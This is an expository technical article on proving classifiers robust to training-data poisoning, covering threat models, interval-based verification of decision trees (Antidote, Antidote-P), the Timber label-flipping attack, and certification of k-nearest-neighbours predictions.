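# Pruning the space of poisoned training sets when certifying robustness to data poisoning

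## Data poisoning, certificates and the number of possible training sets

Data poisoning is the corruption of the examples a machine-learning system learns from, usually by someone who wants to change its later predictions. These examples form the training set T, and each pairs an input, such as an email or a medical scan, with a label, such as "spam" or "benign". A learner L is the algorithm that turns T into a model, written L(T). Given a new, unlabeled test input x, the model predicts the label L(T)(x).

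Anyone who can write into T can influence that prediction without touching the software. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from user reports. An attacker who flags legitimate mail as spam, and spam as harmless, can make the filter let a particular message through. Attackers can also tamper with crowdsourced labels and files from online repositories. Small amounts of bad data can be enough. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that forced chosen misclassifications by poisoning 1% of the training data.

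The same analysis applies to errors that no attacker introduced. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) mentions measurement errors. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) treats historical discrimination as a kind of poisoning, for instance in job evaluations where some women wrongly received a negative label.

One response is to clean the data by deleting or relabelling suspicious examples before training. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, object that such defences often rely on heuristics, and that attackers have got past them by adapting. A certificate is a proof that the prediction would stay the same whichever examples the attacker had tampered with, up to a stated number n, so it doesn't require finding the bad examples. The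 number n is called the poisoning budget.

### Robustness at one test input

Call any training set that is possible under the assumed attack a candidate training set, and write Δ(T) for the collection of all candidates. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, where they present the tree verifier Antidote, define a test input x as robust when

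L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T).

This guarantee applies to a single input x. Earlier guarantees mostly bounded the average accuracy over a population of test cases, often under assumptions about the distribution that produced the data. An attacker targeting one case can change its prediction while barely affecting average accuracy, so Rosenfeld and colleagues prefer a guarantee for each individual when the prediction decides, for example, a loan or parole.

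The definition of robustness does not use the true label of x. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, consider this an advantage because the true label of a new case is often unknown in practice. However, it also means that a robust prediction may be wrong. For example, a learner that always predicts −1 is perfectly robust. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) uses this example to motivate a stronger guarantee, which also requires the prediction to be correct. That guarantee holds only if the true rule belongs to a class fixed in advance.

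Comparing L(T′)(x) with L(T)(x) also assumes that training twice on the same data gives the same model. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to numerical parameters, normally starting from random values and taking the training examples in random order. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, therefore fix both the starting values and the order, so their guarantee applies to only one random seed. They also extend the problem from labels to quantities by finding the largest value that a chosen measure of harm, such as the number of errors on a test set, can take over all candidates. A proven upper bound on that value is also a certificate.

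Every certificate here depends on n, the assumed maximum number of poisoned examples. Li and colleagues describe a trainer who has collected data from untrustworthy sources but is confident that at most n of the examples are poisoned. If the verifier certifies the prediction, the trainer uses it. If the verifier finds a candidate training set that changes the prediction, the trainer discards the prediction. The verifier cannot establish whether the trainer's confidence in n is justified, but it can repeat the test for larger and larger n. The certified radius, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues call it, is the largest n for which the prediction cannot change. Most methods prove only a lower bound on this radius, and those that find its true value are called "exact".

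### Four threat models

A threat model fixes what the attacker could have done, and so which candidates the verifier must account for.

Suppose first that the attacker inserted up to n examples. The trainer holds the result, T, without knowing which examples are foreign or whether there are any. The clean training set is then T with some examples taken out, so the candidates are subsets of the data in hand:

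Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T ∖ T′| ≤ n}.

The examples missing from T′ form its removal set. An empty removal set gives T itself, the case in which nobody attacked.

A label-flipping attacker changes up to n labels and leaves the inputs alone. Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume the given labels are clean and ask what an attacker could do to them, so their candidates are all labellings that differ from the given one in at most n places. In a third model, the attacker alters the inputs of up to n examples, each by no more than a radius ε. This radius might cap the change in any single feature (one number in the input's description, such as the brightness of a pixel). The most permissive of the four models lets the attacker replace up to n examples with arbitrary new ones. For these last two models, Sosnin and colleagues build the candidates around a nominal dataset, meaning the data before any tampering.

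The removal model starts from data that may already be poisoned, while label flips, bounded changes and swaps, as these papers set them up, start from clean data. The difference matters less than one might expect for these three. If one labelling differs from another in at most n places, the second also differs from the first in at most n places, so a set of candidates built around the clean labels contains the poisoned labels, and a set built around the poisoned labels contains the clean ones. Meyer and colleagues use the second reading of label flips, in which the given labels may already be poisoned. Bounded changes are symmetric in the same way, and so are swaps, as long as the permitted replacements include the original examples.

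Subsets have no such symmetry, which limits what a removal-only certificate covers. If T has 1,000 examples and the attacker inserted 10 of them, the clean set is the other 990, and a certificate with a budget of 10 covers it. If the attacker instead deleted 10 examples, the clean set has 1,010 and is not a subset of T. If the attacker flipped a single label, the clean set contains an example, with its original label, that T lacks, so it is not a subset either. The certificate also doesn't cover bad examples added to T in the future, since the resulting sets are supersets of T. Meyer and colleagues define "fake data" (remove up to k examples) and "missing data" (add up to m) as inverse operations, which a user can combine with label flips in a single model.

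*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids the asymmetry by counting the insertions and deletions that separate the clean set from the poisoned one. A changed example counts as two, one deletion and one insertion, so a limit of 10 allows only five changed examples. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) counts a changed example as one but allows no insertions or deletions. It sets separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the size of each feature change, the size of each label change, and the change to the test input. The last limit matters for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker trains the model to misbehave only when a trigger pattern appears in the input. Two papers' claims of robustness to "10 poisoned examples" may therefore differ considerably in strength.

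### How many candidates there are

For removals the count is elementary. There are C(|T|, i) ways to choose which i examples to take out of |T|, and i can be anything from 0 to n, so

|Δₙ(T)| = C(|T|, 0) + C(|T|, 1) + … + C(|T|, n).

With 13 examples and n = 2, this gives 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 training sets. Drews and colleagues use this small example to introduce the problem. (Their general formula starts the sum at i = 1 and so omits T itself, though their 92 includes it.) With 1,000 examples and n = 10, the total is about 10²³. A computer that trained and tested a thousand models a second would need more than eight trillion years to check them all, and raising the budget from 10 to 11 would multiply the work by roughly 90. For 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, a common benchmark, a budget of 50 gives about 10¹⁴¹ training sets.

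Label flips produce at least as many candidate training sets as removals. With two classes, each flip has only one possible outcome, so the counts are the same. With K classes, each of the i changed labels can take K − 1 wrong values, which multiplies the i-th term by (K − 1)ⁱ. For 13 examples, ten classes and up to two flips, this gives 6,436 candidates instead of 92. If the attacker can change real-valued features or add arbitrary examples, there are infinitely many candidates, so listing them all is impossible even in principle.

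### Enumerating and retraining

For removals, the definition of robustness doubles as an algorithm. Li and colleagues write it out as the baseline that a better verifier has to beat:

1. Train on T and record the prediction y for x.
2. Take a candidate T′ from Δₙ(T) that has not yet had its turn, train on it from scratch, and record its prediction y′.
3. If y′ differs from y, stop with the verdict "falsified" and hand over the removal set T ∖ T′ as evidence.
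4. If no candidates remain, stop with "certified". If time has run out, stop with "unknown". Otherwise go back to step 2.

Their paper deals with the k-nearest-neighbours learner, which gives x the most common label among the K training examples closest to it, and they find three kinds of waste in the loop. First, the loop checks every candidate before it certifies x, even when nearly all the examples around x carry the same label and no removal of n examples could change the outcome, as is often the case. Second, when x is not robust, most candidates are still harmless, and the loop has no way to check the harmful ones first. Third, it retrains from scratch for each candidate, although two candidates that differ in a handful of examples share nearly all of their computation.

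Each of these problems has its own solution, and a verifier can use one without the others. A quick proof of robustness settles the easy cases, a narrower search skips harmless training sets, and incremental checking reduces repeated work by updating stored results for the few examples that changed.

### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some candidate training set would change. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every prediction that is robust. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "certified" is complete. The enumeration loop has both properties when there are finitely many candidates and no time limit, so it can serve as the ground truth on small datasets.

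Methods that must finish in reasonable time usually give up completeness and keep soundness. Soundness matters more if people are going to rely on the certificates, because an unsound verifier can certify predictions that are not robust, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some that are. A prediction is "certified" if the verifier has proved it robust. It is "falsified" if the verifier has produced a candidate training set on which the learner gives a different answer, which anyone can check by retraining. All other predictions are "unknown", and many sound but incomplete verifiers can return only "certified" or "unknown". A low certification rate from such a verifier may reflect fragile predictions or a weak proof method, and the rate alone does not show which.

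Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and use "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete. Other authors use the two words interchangeably.

### Over-approximation in a small example

Verifiers usually avoid enumeration by computing with descriptions that each represent many datasets or values. The interval [0.2, 0.6] represents every number from 0.2 to 0.6, and a table of label counts represents every dataset with those counts. A family of such descriptions, together with rules for computing with them, is called an abstract domain. The verifier replaces each step of the learner with a version that works on descriptions. If a step's input description includes a real value, its output description must include the real result for that value. A description that also includes values no candidate could produce is an over-approximation.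 A proof that holds for everything in the description still holds for every real candidate in it.

In a small decision tree from Drews and colleagues, one branch contains seven white examples and two black ones. Suppose a learner is trained on these nine examples and returns the more common label, and an attacker may have inserted up to two of them. The clean set then has between 5 and 7 white examples and between 7 and 9 examples in total. Dividing the first interval by the second puts the white share in [5/9, 1], and the same calculation puts the black share in [0, 2/7]. The lowest white share, 0.56, exceeds the highest black share, 0.29, so these two divisions are enough to certify that the learner returns white for all 46 candidate training sets.

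The lower bound of 5/9 is too pessimistic. It pairs the fewest possible white examples with the largest possible total, but removing two white examples also reduces the total to seven, so the true minimum is 5/7. Plain interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds the numerator and denominator separately, though the looser bound does no harm at n = 2.

When the budget rises to four, the white share becomes [3/9, 1], with the upper end capped at 1, and the black share becomes [0, 2/5]. The proof fails because the intervals overlap (0.33 is less than 0.40). Yet the prediction is still robust, since even the worst case, removing four white examples, leaves three white against two black. With a budget of six, the intervals also overlap, but the prediction is not robust, since removing six white examples leaves one white against two black and changes the answer. The interval calculation returns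 "unknown" in both cases. Meyer and colleagues state as a general rule for their own method that overlapping intervals are inconclusive and can never falsify robustness, because the overlap may consist entirely of values that no dataset produces.

For n = 4, the proof succeeds if we calculate the lowest and highest shares that white and black can actually have among five remaining examples, which are [3/5, 1] for white and [0, 2/5] for black. Drews and colleagues use this sharper rule in their implementation, where it adds little computation. Greater precision often requires more. Sosnin and colleagues compare three ways to bound the parameters of a neural network. Separate intervals for each parameter are fast to compute but ignore all connections between parameters. Polytopes (regions bounded by flat faces) keep some of these connections but require solving optimisation problems at every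 training step. Mixed-integer constraints are the tightest but lead to NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. The bounds also become looser during training, because each step takes the previous step's over-approximation as its input.

### Safe pruning and unsafe shortcuts

A verifier can also cut the space with a dominance bound, which proves that some candidates need no check. In the nine-example case with n = 4 there are 256 candidates. For this learner, removing a white example always hurts white at least as much as removing a black one or removing nothing. The candidate that loses four white examples is therefore at least as harmful as any of the other 255, so the verifier only has to check that one. Unlike the intervals, this bound also settles the harder budget, n = 6, where the worst candidate has one white and two black examples. That candidate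 is the concrete evidence that a verdict of "falsified" requires.

The argument for leaving out candidate training sets has to hold for the whole learner. With nearest neighbours, it is safe to consider only poisoned examples close to x if K is fixed in advance, because only close neighbours vote. But standard implementations test many values of K on the training data and keep the one with the lowest error. Li and colleagues show that a poisoned example far from x can shift the chosen K from 3 to 5 and change the label of x without being among its three nearest neighbours. They call an earlier certifier by Jia and colleagues unsound for this reason. The charge is fair if the claim is about the full learner, but Jia and colleagues took K as given, and the objection does not invalidate a certificate for a fixed K.

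A search for counterexamples can safely skip poisoned training sets without proving that they leave the prediction unchanged. An attack algorithm may check a few thousand promising candidates and ignore the remaining 10²³. If one of those candidates changes the prediction, the verdict is "falsified", regardless of how the search found it. If none does, the verdict is "unknown", however thorough the search was.

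## Decision trees: training once on all possible subsets

A decision tree classifies an input with a series of yes/no questions about its features. Antidote, the verifier that Drews and colleagues built, runs the tree learner once on a compact description of all the candidate training sets, instead of growing a new tree for each one. It handles attackers who inserted up to n examples.

### How a tree chooses its questions

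The 13-example dataset behind the count of 92 candidates has a single numerical feature. The examples with values 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those with values 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. A question such as "is the value at most 10?" splits the examples into two groups, and the learner looks for a split whose groups each contain mostly one colour. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If pᵢ is the share of class i in the group, then

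impurity = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The impurity is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for a group divided equally between two. To score a split, the learner multiplies the impurity of each group by the number of examples in it and adds the two products. It then chooses the split with the lowest score.

Splitting at 10 puts seven white and two black examples on one side (impurity 0.35) and four black examples on the other (impurity 0), so the score is 9 × 0.35, or about 3.1. Splitting at 11 moves one more black example to the mixed side and raises the score to 4.2. (Drews and colleagues print 3.2 for this split, but their formula gives 4.2.) No other split scores lower than the one at 10, so the learner chooses it and then splits each of the two groups in the same way. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class or the tree reaches a preset depth. The final groups are the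 leaves, and each leaf predicts its most common label.

A test input reaches only one leaf of a decision tree, so Drews and colleagues verify a version of the learner that builds only the path to that leaf. It finds the best split, keeps the training examples that fall on the same side as the test input, and repeats. The prediction is the same as the full tree's, because splits elsewhere in the tree don't affect the examples in this leaf. Verification is much easier this way because it only requires describing a shrinking set of examples, rather than every possible tree in all its different shapes.

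### The pair ⟨T, n⟩

Antidote represents the candidates by a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for every subset formed by removing at most n examples from T. At the start of training, the pair describes the candidates exactly. It consists of one dataset and one number, so its size hardly changes whether it stands for 92 subsets or 10¹⁷⁴. Antidote then replaces each step of the learner with a corresponding step that works on pairs.

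The simplest is filtering, which keeps the examples on the test input's side of a split. If T′ is the part of T on that side, ⟨T, n⟩ becomes ⟨T′, n⟩, or ⟨T′, |T′|⟩ if fewer than n examples are left. The budget stays at n because all the inserted examples might be on this side. This is reasonable for either side alone, but a split's score adds up both sides, and Antidote gives each the full budget even though the two sides together contain at most n inserted examples.

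Next come the class shares. If cᵢ of the examples in T belong to class i, plain interval arithmetic bounds the share of that class by

[max(0, cᵢ − n), cᵢ] / [|T| − n, |T|].

For the group of seven white and two black examples at n = 2, this gives the intervals worked out earlier, [5/9, 1] for white and [0, 2/7] for black. Antidote's sharper rule raises the lower bound for white to its exact value, 5/7.

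Antidote then puts these intervals into the formulas for impurity and score. It has no sharper rule for this step than interval arithmetic, which multiplies p by 1 − p as if the two could vary separately, and so can combine a high p with a high 1 − p. For the same group, this gives an upper bound of 0.57 on the impurity, even with exact intervals for the class shares. The most mixed group that any candidate can produce has five white and two black examples, and its impurity is only 0.41. The interval for the group's size adds to the error. As a result, the upper bound on the score of the split at 10 is 5.1, although no candidate gives it more than 3.1.

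### Dropping the splits that cannot win

Different candidates may lead the learner to different splits, so Antidote has to keep every split that could be the best for some candidate. It computes a score interval for each split and finds the smallest upper bound, U. If a split's lower bound is greater than U, that split scores worse on every candidate than the split whose upper bound is U, so Antidote can drop it without checking each candidate individually.

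For the 13 examples with a budget of one, using the exact class shares gives the split at 10 a score bounded between 1.5 and 3.94, and 3.94 is the smallest upper bound of any split. Antidote drops the split at 1 because its lower bound, 4.0, is above 3.94, and keeps the split at 4 because its lower bound is only 3.57. However, no candidate training set would lead the learner to choose the split at 4, because its actual score never falls below 5.5 and the split at 10 never scores above 3.1.

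This extra split is enough to make the proof fail. Suppose the test input has the value 5. The split at 4 would send it to a group with four white and four black examples, where removing a single example decides the majority. Under these rules the result is "unknown", even though all 14 candidates predict white. The intervals are very wide because one example is 8% of this dataset. In their experiments, Drews and colleagues mostly get their certificates with budgets around or below 1% of the training set, where the intervals are much tighter.

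Some splits exist only for some candidates. The split at 0 separates a single example from the rest. If the attacker inserted that example, the split leaves one side empty on the clean data, and the learner would exclude it. Using its upper bound as U could then eliminate the split that the learner chooses. Antidote therefore computes U only from splits that leave both sides non-empty for every candidate. If there are none, it keeps every split that leaves both sides non-empty for at least one candidate, and it also allows for the learner finding no split and stopping.

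### Joining the cases and reading off the verdict

When several splits survive, the test input may end up in different groups, and each group has its own pair. The simplest way to continue is to merge the pairs into one that covers them all. Drews and colleagues call this operation a join:

⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁)⟩.

The new budget must be this large for the result to be sound. Any subset that belongs to the first pair can be reached from the union by removing the examples that are only in T₂ and then up to n₁ more. The same reasoning applies to the second pair.

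One of their examples shows how this can make the description far less precise, even though a split is supposed to narrow it. A group contains nine examples with values from 0 to 10, the budget is one, and the test input has the value 4. Suppose the splits at 3 and 4 both survive. With the split at 3, the input joins the examples 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With the split at 4, it joins 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each pair stands for six subsets (the five examples with none or one of them removed), so the two cover 12 in total. Their union contains all nine examples. Getting from it to either group takes four removals, and the attacker may account for one more, so the joined pair has a budget of five. It covers 382 subsets, while the pair before the split covered only 10.

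The precision lost in the join affects whether the prediction can be certified. The group with values 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 has four white examples and one black, so white wins whichever example is removed. After the join, white's share lies in [1/2, 1] and black's in [0, 1/2]. These intervals allow a tie, so they do not prove that white wins.

Antidote can avoid this by keeping a separate pair for each case instead of joining them. Drews and colleagues call this version Disjuncts and the version with a single merged pair Box. With Disjuncts, the list of pairs may grow with every split, since each pair can again leave several splits possible. In the example above, even Disjuncts cannot certify the input, because the other group has three white and two black examples and removing a white one produces a tie. But if the tree goes deeper, Disjuncts can continue from two small groups with a budget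 of one instead of one large group with a budget of five.

The learner also stops early when a group contains only one class, which may happen sooner for some candidates than for others. For each class, Antidote checks whether at most n removals could remove every example of the other classes. With seven white and two black examples and n = 2, removing both black examples leaves seven white examples and no further removals. Antidote therefore adds the pair ⟨seven white examples, 0⟩ to the possible results. It also continues with the original pair, in case the learner did not stop.

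At the end of the path, the verifier applies dominance again. It computes bounds on each class's share in the final pair and certifies the input if one class's lower bound exceeds the upper bound of every other class. With Disjuncts, there can be several final pairs, and the same class must meet this condition in all of them. The inequality is strict because the learner may break ties either way. Every step over-approximates, so the certificates are sound, but when Antidote cannot certify an input, it returns only "unknown".

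### What Antidote certified

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on trees with one to four levels. Their most detailed results are for MNIST-1-7-Binary, a version of the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens in which every pixel is black or white. At three levels the tree classifies 97.8% of the test images correctly, so the certificates concern a useful model. The following results are for 100 randomly chosen test images, three levels and a budget of 64, about 0.5% of the training set:

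| | Box | Disjuncts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs certified, out of 100 | 15 | 52 |
| Average time per input | 0.7 s | 32 s |
| Memory | 150 MB | 1,650 MB |

Disjuncts certifies more than three times as many images as Box, but takes about 45 times as long and needs 11 times the memory. It certifies 37 of the 85 images that Box fails to certify, so joining accounts for those failures. It is unknown how many of the remaining 48 images are robust.

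The running time of Disjuncts rises steeply with the depth of the tree. At the same budget, the average was 0.3 seconds for one level, 0.5 for two, 32 for three and 933 for four. With four levels and a budget of 128, every Disjuncts run hit the one-hour limit, while Box still certified one image. Box never timed out, and 95% of its runs finished within 20 seconds. The comparison somewhat favors Box, because the experiment raised the budget only as long as a method was still certifying inputs. Box stopped certifying inputs sooner, so it was run on fewer of the hard cases.

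Real-valued features make the problem much harder. The learner places its thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the data, so removing an example can create a new threshold. If 3, 4 and 7 are consecutive values and the attacker inserted the 4, the clean data would have a threshold at 5. With n possible removals, there may be about (n + 1)·|T| thresholds to consider. Antidote groups them into splits whose threshold lies somewhere between a and b. An input inside that range could go down either branch, so Antidote has to follow both.

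The effect is clear on MNIST-1-7-Real, which has the same images with their original greyscale values. With two levels and a budget of 64, at least one of the two domains succeeded for 38 of the 100 inputs, in about 800 seconds on average. Each of those 38 certificates covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ candidates. With three levels, Disjuncts timed out on every input, even when the budget was 0.05% of the training set, or about six images. The type of feature can affect running time more than the number of examples does. With three levels and a budget of about 0.5%, a breast-cancer dataset with 456 training examples and 30 real-valued features took 26 seconds per input, almost as long as the 13,007 black-and-white images.

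Deeper trees usually lower the certification rate as well, but the small Iris dataset of flower measurements is an exception. Antidote could certify almost nothing there with one level because the model was fragile, not because the proof method was weak. One leaf was split 50/50 between two species, so a single training example could decide the prediction for every input that reached it. A second level separates the two species and makes the predictions more stable.

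These measurements are more than six years old and come from a single-threaded prototype. Newer hardware would shorten the times, but the number of separate cases would still grow with depth and budget.

### Flipped labels and missing records

In 2021, Meyer and colleagues extended Antidote beyond insertions to cover label flips and missing records. Their tool, Antidote-P, lets the user define a "bias model" of which errors the data may contain, how common they may be and whose records they may affect. For the job evaluations mentioned earlier, a user might specify that up to 1% of the women wrongly received a negative label.

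Most of Antidote carries over, because the scores and the verdict depend on the data only through the class shares and group sizes. What changes is how these can vary. If up to m records are missing, the share of class i is lowest when all m belong to other classes and highest when they all belong to class i:

[cᵢ / (|T| + m), (cᵢ + m) / (|T| + m)].

If up to l labels are wrong, the size of the group stays the same and only the numerator moves:

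[(cᵢ − min(l, cᵢ)) / |T|, (cᵢ + min(l, |T| − cᵢ)) / |T|].

When features are real-valued, a missing record could have had any feature values, so the formula for missing records covers infinitely many candidates. This doesn't change the calculation, because only the missing record's label affects the share. Filtering does need one adjustment, because once the learner has split the data, a record can be missing from a group only if its features would have put it there.

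The leaf with seven white and two black examples allows a direct comparison of the three kinds of corruption:

| Corruption | White share, budget 2 | Black share, budget 2 | Largest budget at which white always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted examples | [5/7, 1] | [0, 2/7] | 4 |
| Missing examples | [7/11, 9/11] | [2/11, 4/11] | 4 |
| Flipped labels | [5/9, 1] | [0, 4/9] | 2 |

Flips do more damage because each one moves an example from white to black, narrowing the lead by two. Meyer and colleagues prove that the intervals for a single kind of corruption are exact, meaning that some candidate reaches each end. When a bias model combines several kinds, the intervals remain sound but can be too wide. For a combined model, Antidote-P adds missing records first, then flips labels, then removes fake records, because this order produces every dataset that any other order could.

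Antidote-P keeps its cases separate, as Disjuncts does. Meyer and colleagues ran it on three fairness datasets: Adult Income (32,561 training records), COMPAS (4,629 records used to predict reoffending) and Drug Consumption (1,262). They stopped adding levels to the tree when another level improved accuracy by no more than one percentage point, which gave two levels for Adult Income and one for the others. With up to 0.2% of the labels flipped, the tool certified 94.5% of test inputs for Drug Consumption, 70.2% for Adult Income and 47.8% for COMPAS. At 1%, the rate fell to 7.1% for Drug Consumption and 3.0% for COMPAS, and the Adult Income runs exceeded the 96 GB of memory available.

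Meyer and colleagues suggest that the differences between datasets depend on how cleanly the first split separates the classes. On their normalised measure, where lower is cleaner, the best first split scores 0.30 for Adult Income, 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.45 for COMPAS. This fits the poor result for COMPAS but doesn't explain why Drug Consumption does better than Adult Income, which has a cleaner split. A likely reason is that the Adult Income tree has an extra level. In a separate test with 0.1% of labels flipped, going from one level to two and then three reduced the certification rate from 71.5% to 51.5% and then 34.0% for COMPAS, and from 94.5% to 83.8% and then 8.5% for Drug Consumption.

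This drop occurs because filtering assigns the full budget of flips to each group after a split. All the flips could be in any one group, so the share of a group that might be corrupt grows as the groups shrink. If a split divides the data in half, for example, a possible corruption rate of 0.1% at the top becomes 0.2% one level down.

A more specific assumption about the attacker can recover some certificates. When Meyer and colleagues allowed label flips only among Black people with a positive label, the certification rate for COMPAS at 0.2% flips rose from 47.8% to 71.5%. Assuming that the attacker can change only labels also helps. A flip is equivalent to removing a record and adding it back with another label, so a model that allows 0.1% removals and 0.1% additions includes every dataset that 0.1% flips can produce, and many more. The tool certified 71.5% of COMPAS inputs under 0.1%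 flips but only about half under the broader model.

The running time depends strongly on the number of distinct feature values, because each adds a possible split. Adult Income has 22,100 distinct values, compared with 219 for Drug Consumption and 53 for COMPAS. Certifying one Adult Income input took 0.6 seconds when up to 0.1% of labels might be wrong, 810 seconds at 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 GB of memory at 0.6%. Inputs from the other two datasets typically took less than a tenth of a second.

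### Bounding robustness from the other side

The share of inputs that Antidote or Antidote-P certifies is a lower bound on the share that is robust. An attack provides an upper bound, because any input whose prediction it changes is not robust at the attack's poisoning budget. Comparing the two bounds helps show how much of a low certification rate is due to the verifier rather than to inputs that are not robust.

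Meyer and colleagues first attempted this by trial and error. For 100 COMPAS test inputs, they tried 10,000 random sets of label flips and retrained the tree each time. Flipping 0.5% of labels changed the prediction for four inputs, and flipping 3% changed it for 32. The verifier certified only 9.3% of inputs at 0.5%, so about 87% remained undecided. At 3%, 68% were still undecided. Random flips are a weak attack, so many of the undecided inputs may well be fragile.

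The random tests were more informative about differences between groups. With 0.4% of labels flipped, Antidote-P certified 50.4% of White women in COMPAS, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. Loose intervals could have caused this gap, but randomly flipping 3% of labels also affected Black people more, changing the prediction for 50% of Black women and 37% of Black men, against 29% of White women and 27% of White men. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the disparity comes from the data. The percentages for each group are rough because there were only 100 test inputs.

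A stronger attack needs to choose its flips deliberately. The obvious greedy method tries flipping each training label in turn, retrains the tree each time, keeps the flip that does the most damage, and repeats the process. For 5,000 examples and 500 flips, this means growing 2.5 million trees. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack, Timber, that gets the same result with much less retraining, because a single flip usually leaves most of the tree intact.

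For each node of the tree, Timber records which training examples are "stable", meaning that flipping their label would not change the node's chosen split. Like Antidote, it relies on the quality of a split depending only on counts. (Its trees use entropy instead of Gini impurity, but the argument is the same.) Flipping one label can affect a given split in only four ways, because the example is either positive or negative and falls on either the left or the right. Timber recalculates the quality of every split for these four cases. If flipping an example's label would make another split better than the chosen one, that example is not stable.

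Timber tests each flip incrementally. It follows the example down from the top of the tree to the first node where it is not stable, and retrains only the part of the tree below that point. In an illustration from the paper, the tree has 1,000 training examples and the affected part contains 400. Timber's calculation is exact, whereas Antidote's is approximate, because Timber considers one flip at a time and updates its records before choosing the next.

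Calzavara and colleagues tested the Timber attack on random forests, which combine the votes of several trees. They let it flip up to 10% of the training labels, choosing only examples of the positive class. On Spambase, a collection of emails, Timber needed 3 hours and 7 minutes, and the plain greedy method needed 6 hours and 55 minutes. On Musk2, a larger dataset, Timber finished in 1 hour and 41 minutes, while the greedy method exceeded the ten-hour limit. On a small breast-cancer dataset, Timber was slightly slower because its bookkeeping took longer than the retraining it saved. A faster variant accepts the first flip that does any damage and begins with the examples that take the least computation to test. It cut the time for Musk2 to 29 minutes.

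The attacks lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, from 0.88 to 0.39 on Musk2, from 0.98 to 0.58 on a wine dataset and from 0.92 to 0.70 on Spambase. Two general-purpose defences recovered part of the loss, but on average the F1 score stayed about 0.16 below its original value.

Results like these can limit how many inputs any verifier could certify. If an attack with a given budget lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, it must have changed the prediction for at least 20% of the test inputs, so no sound verifier can certify more than 80% of them at that budget. The true limit is probably lower, because Timber is designed to reduce overall accuracy, and a prediction it leaves unchanged might still change under an attack aimed at that specific input. Timber's experiments use forests and other datasets, so they don't show how many of the inputs that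 Antidote-P left undecided have predictions an attack could change. Finding out would require an attack on the same single trees that picks its flips separately for each test input.

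## Nearest neighbours: certifying from label counts

The k-nearest-neighbours learner (KNN) stores the training set. To classify a test input x, it finds the K stored examples closest to x, usually by Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between two lists of features), and predicts their most common label. For a given K, the prediction depends only on how many of these neighbours have each label, so certifying it largely involves counting labels. Standard implementations also choose K from the training data, which complicates certification.

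### How the learner chooses K

If K is very small, a single odd example near x can decide the prediction. If K is very large, the vote includes examples that have little in common with x. Implementations therefore try a list of candidate values and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. They measure the errors by p-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the training set at random into p groups of roughly equal size.
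2. For one candidate K, predict the label of every example in one group, using only the other p − 1 groups as possible neighbours, and record the share of wrong predictions.
3. Do the same for each of the other groups and average the p error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every candidate K and choose the value with the lowest average.

If 1,000 examples are split into p = 10 groups, each example gets its prediction from the 900 in the other groups. Without this separation, every example would be its own nearest neighbour, and K = 1 would appear to make no errors.

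Choosing K takes almost all of the computing time. Li and colleagues say that for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this may take 30 minutes, while predicting one label may take less than a minute. At that speed, repeating the choice for just 1,000 candidate training sets would take about three weeks.

### Direct and indirect influence

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways in which poison can change a prediction. One is direct influence, where the poison changes the neighbours of x. Suppose K = 3 and the nearest examples are labelled, in order, triangle, star and star. The learner predicts star. If an attacker inserts a triangle very close to x, it adds a vote for triangle and pushes out the third neighbour, a star, so the vote goes from 2–1 for star to 2–1 for triangle. Only examples near x can have this effect.

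Poison influences the prediction indirectly when it changes K. An inserted example far from x can do this by causing cross-validation errors on the training examples near it. Suppose K = 3 makes 8 errors on the clean data and K = 5 makes 9. If the inserted example causes two more errors for K = 3 and none for K = 5, the learner switches to K = 5, and two more examples vote on x. If both are triangles, the prediction changes from star to triangle by 3 votes to 2, although the three nearest neighbours are the same as before.

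Indirect influence is harder to verify, because the poison could be anywhere in the training set.

### The quick check

The procedure that Li and colleagues call QuickCertify gets around this problem by making no attempt to work out which K the learner would choose. It applies the following test to every candidate K, with a poisoning budget of n:

1. Find the winning label y among the K nearest neighbours of x.
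2. Take the K + n nearest neighbours and remove n examples labelled y.
3. Check that y still has more votes than any other label.

QuickCertify certifies the prediction if every K passes with the same label y. Otherwise it returns "unknown", and a slower search runs.

Suppose K = 5 is the only candidate value, n = 2, and the five nearest neighbours are four stars and one triangle. The result depends on the next two neighbours:

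| | Next two are stars | Next two are triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Seven nearest | 6 stars, 1 triangle | 4 stars, 3 triangles |
| After removing two stars | 4 stars, 1 triangle | 2 stars, 3 triangles |
| Verdict | certified | unknown |

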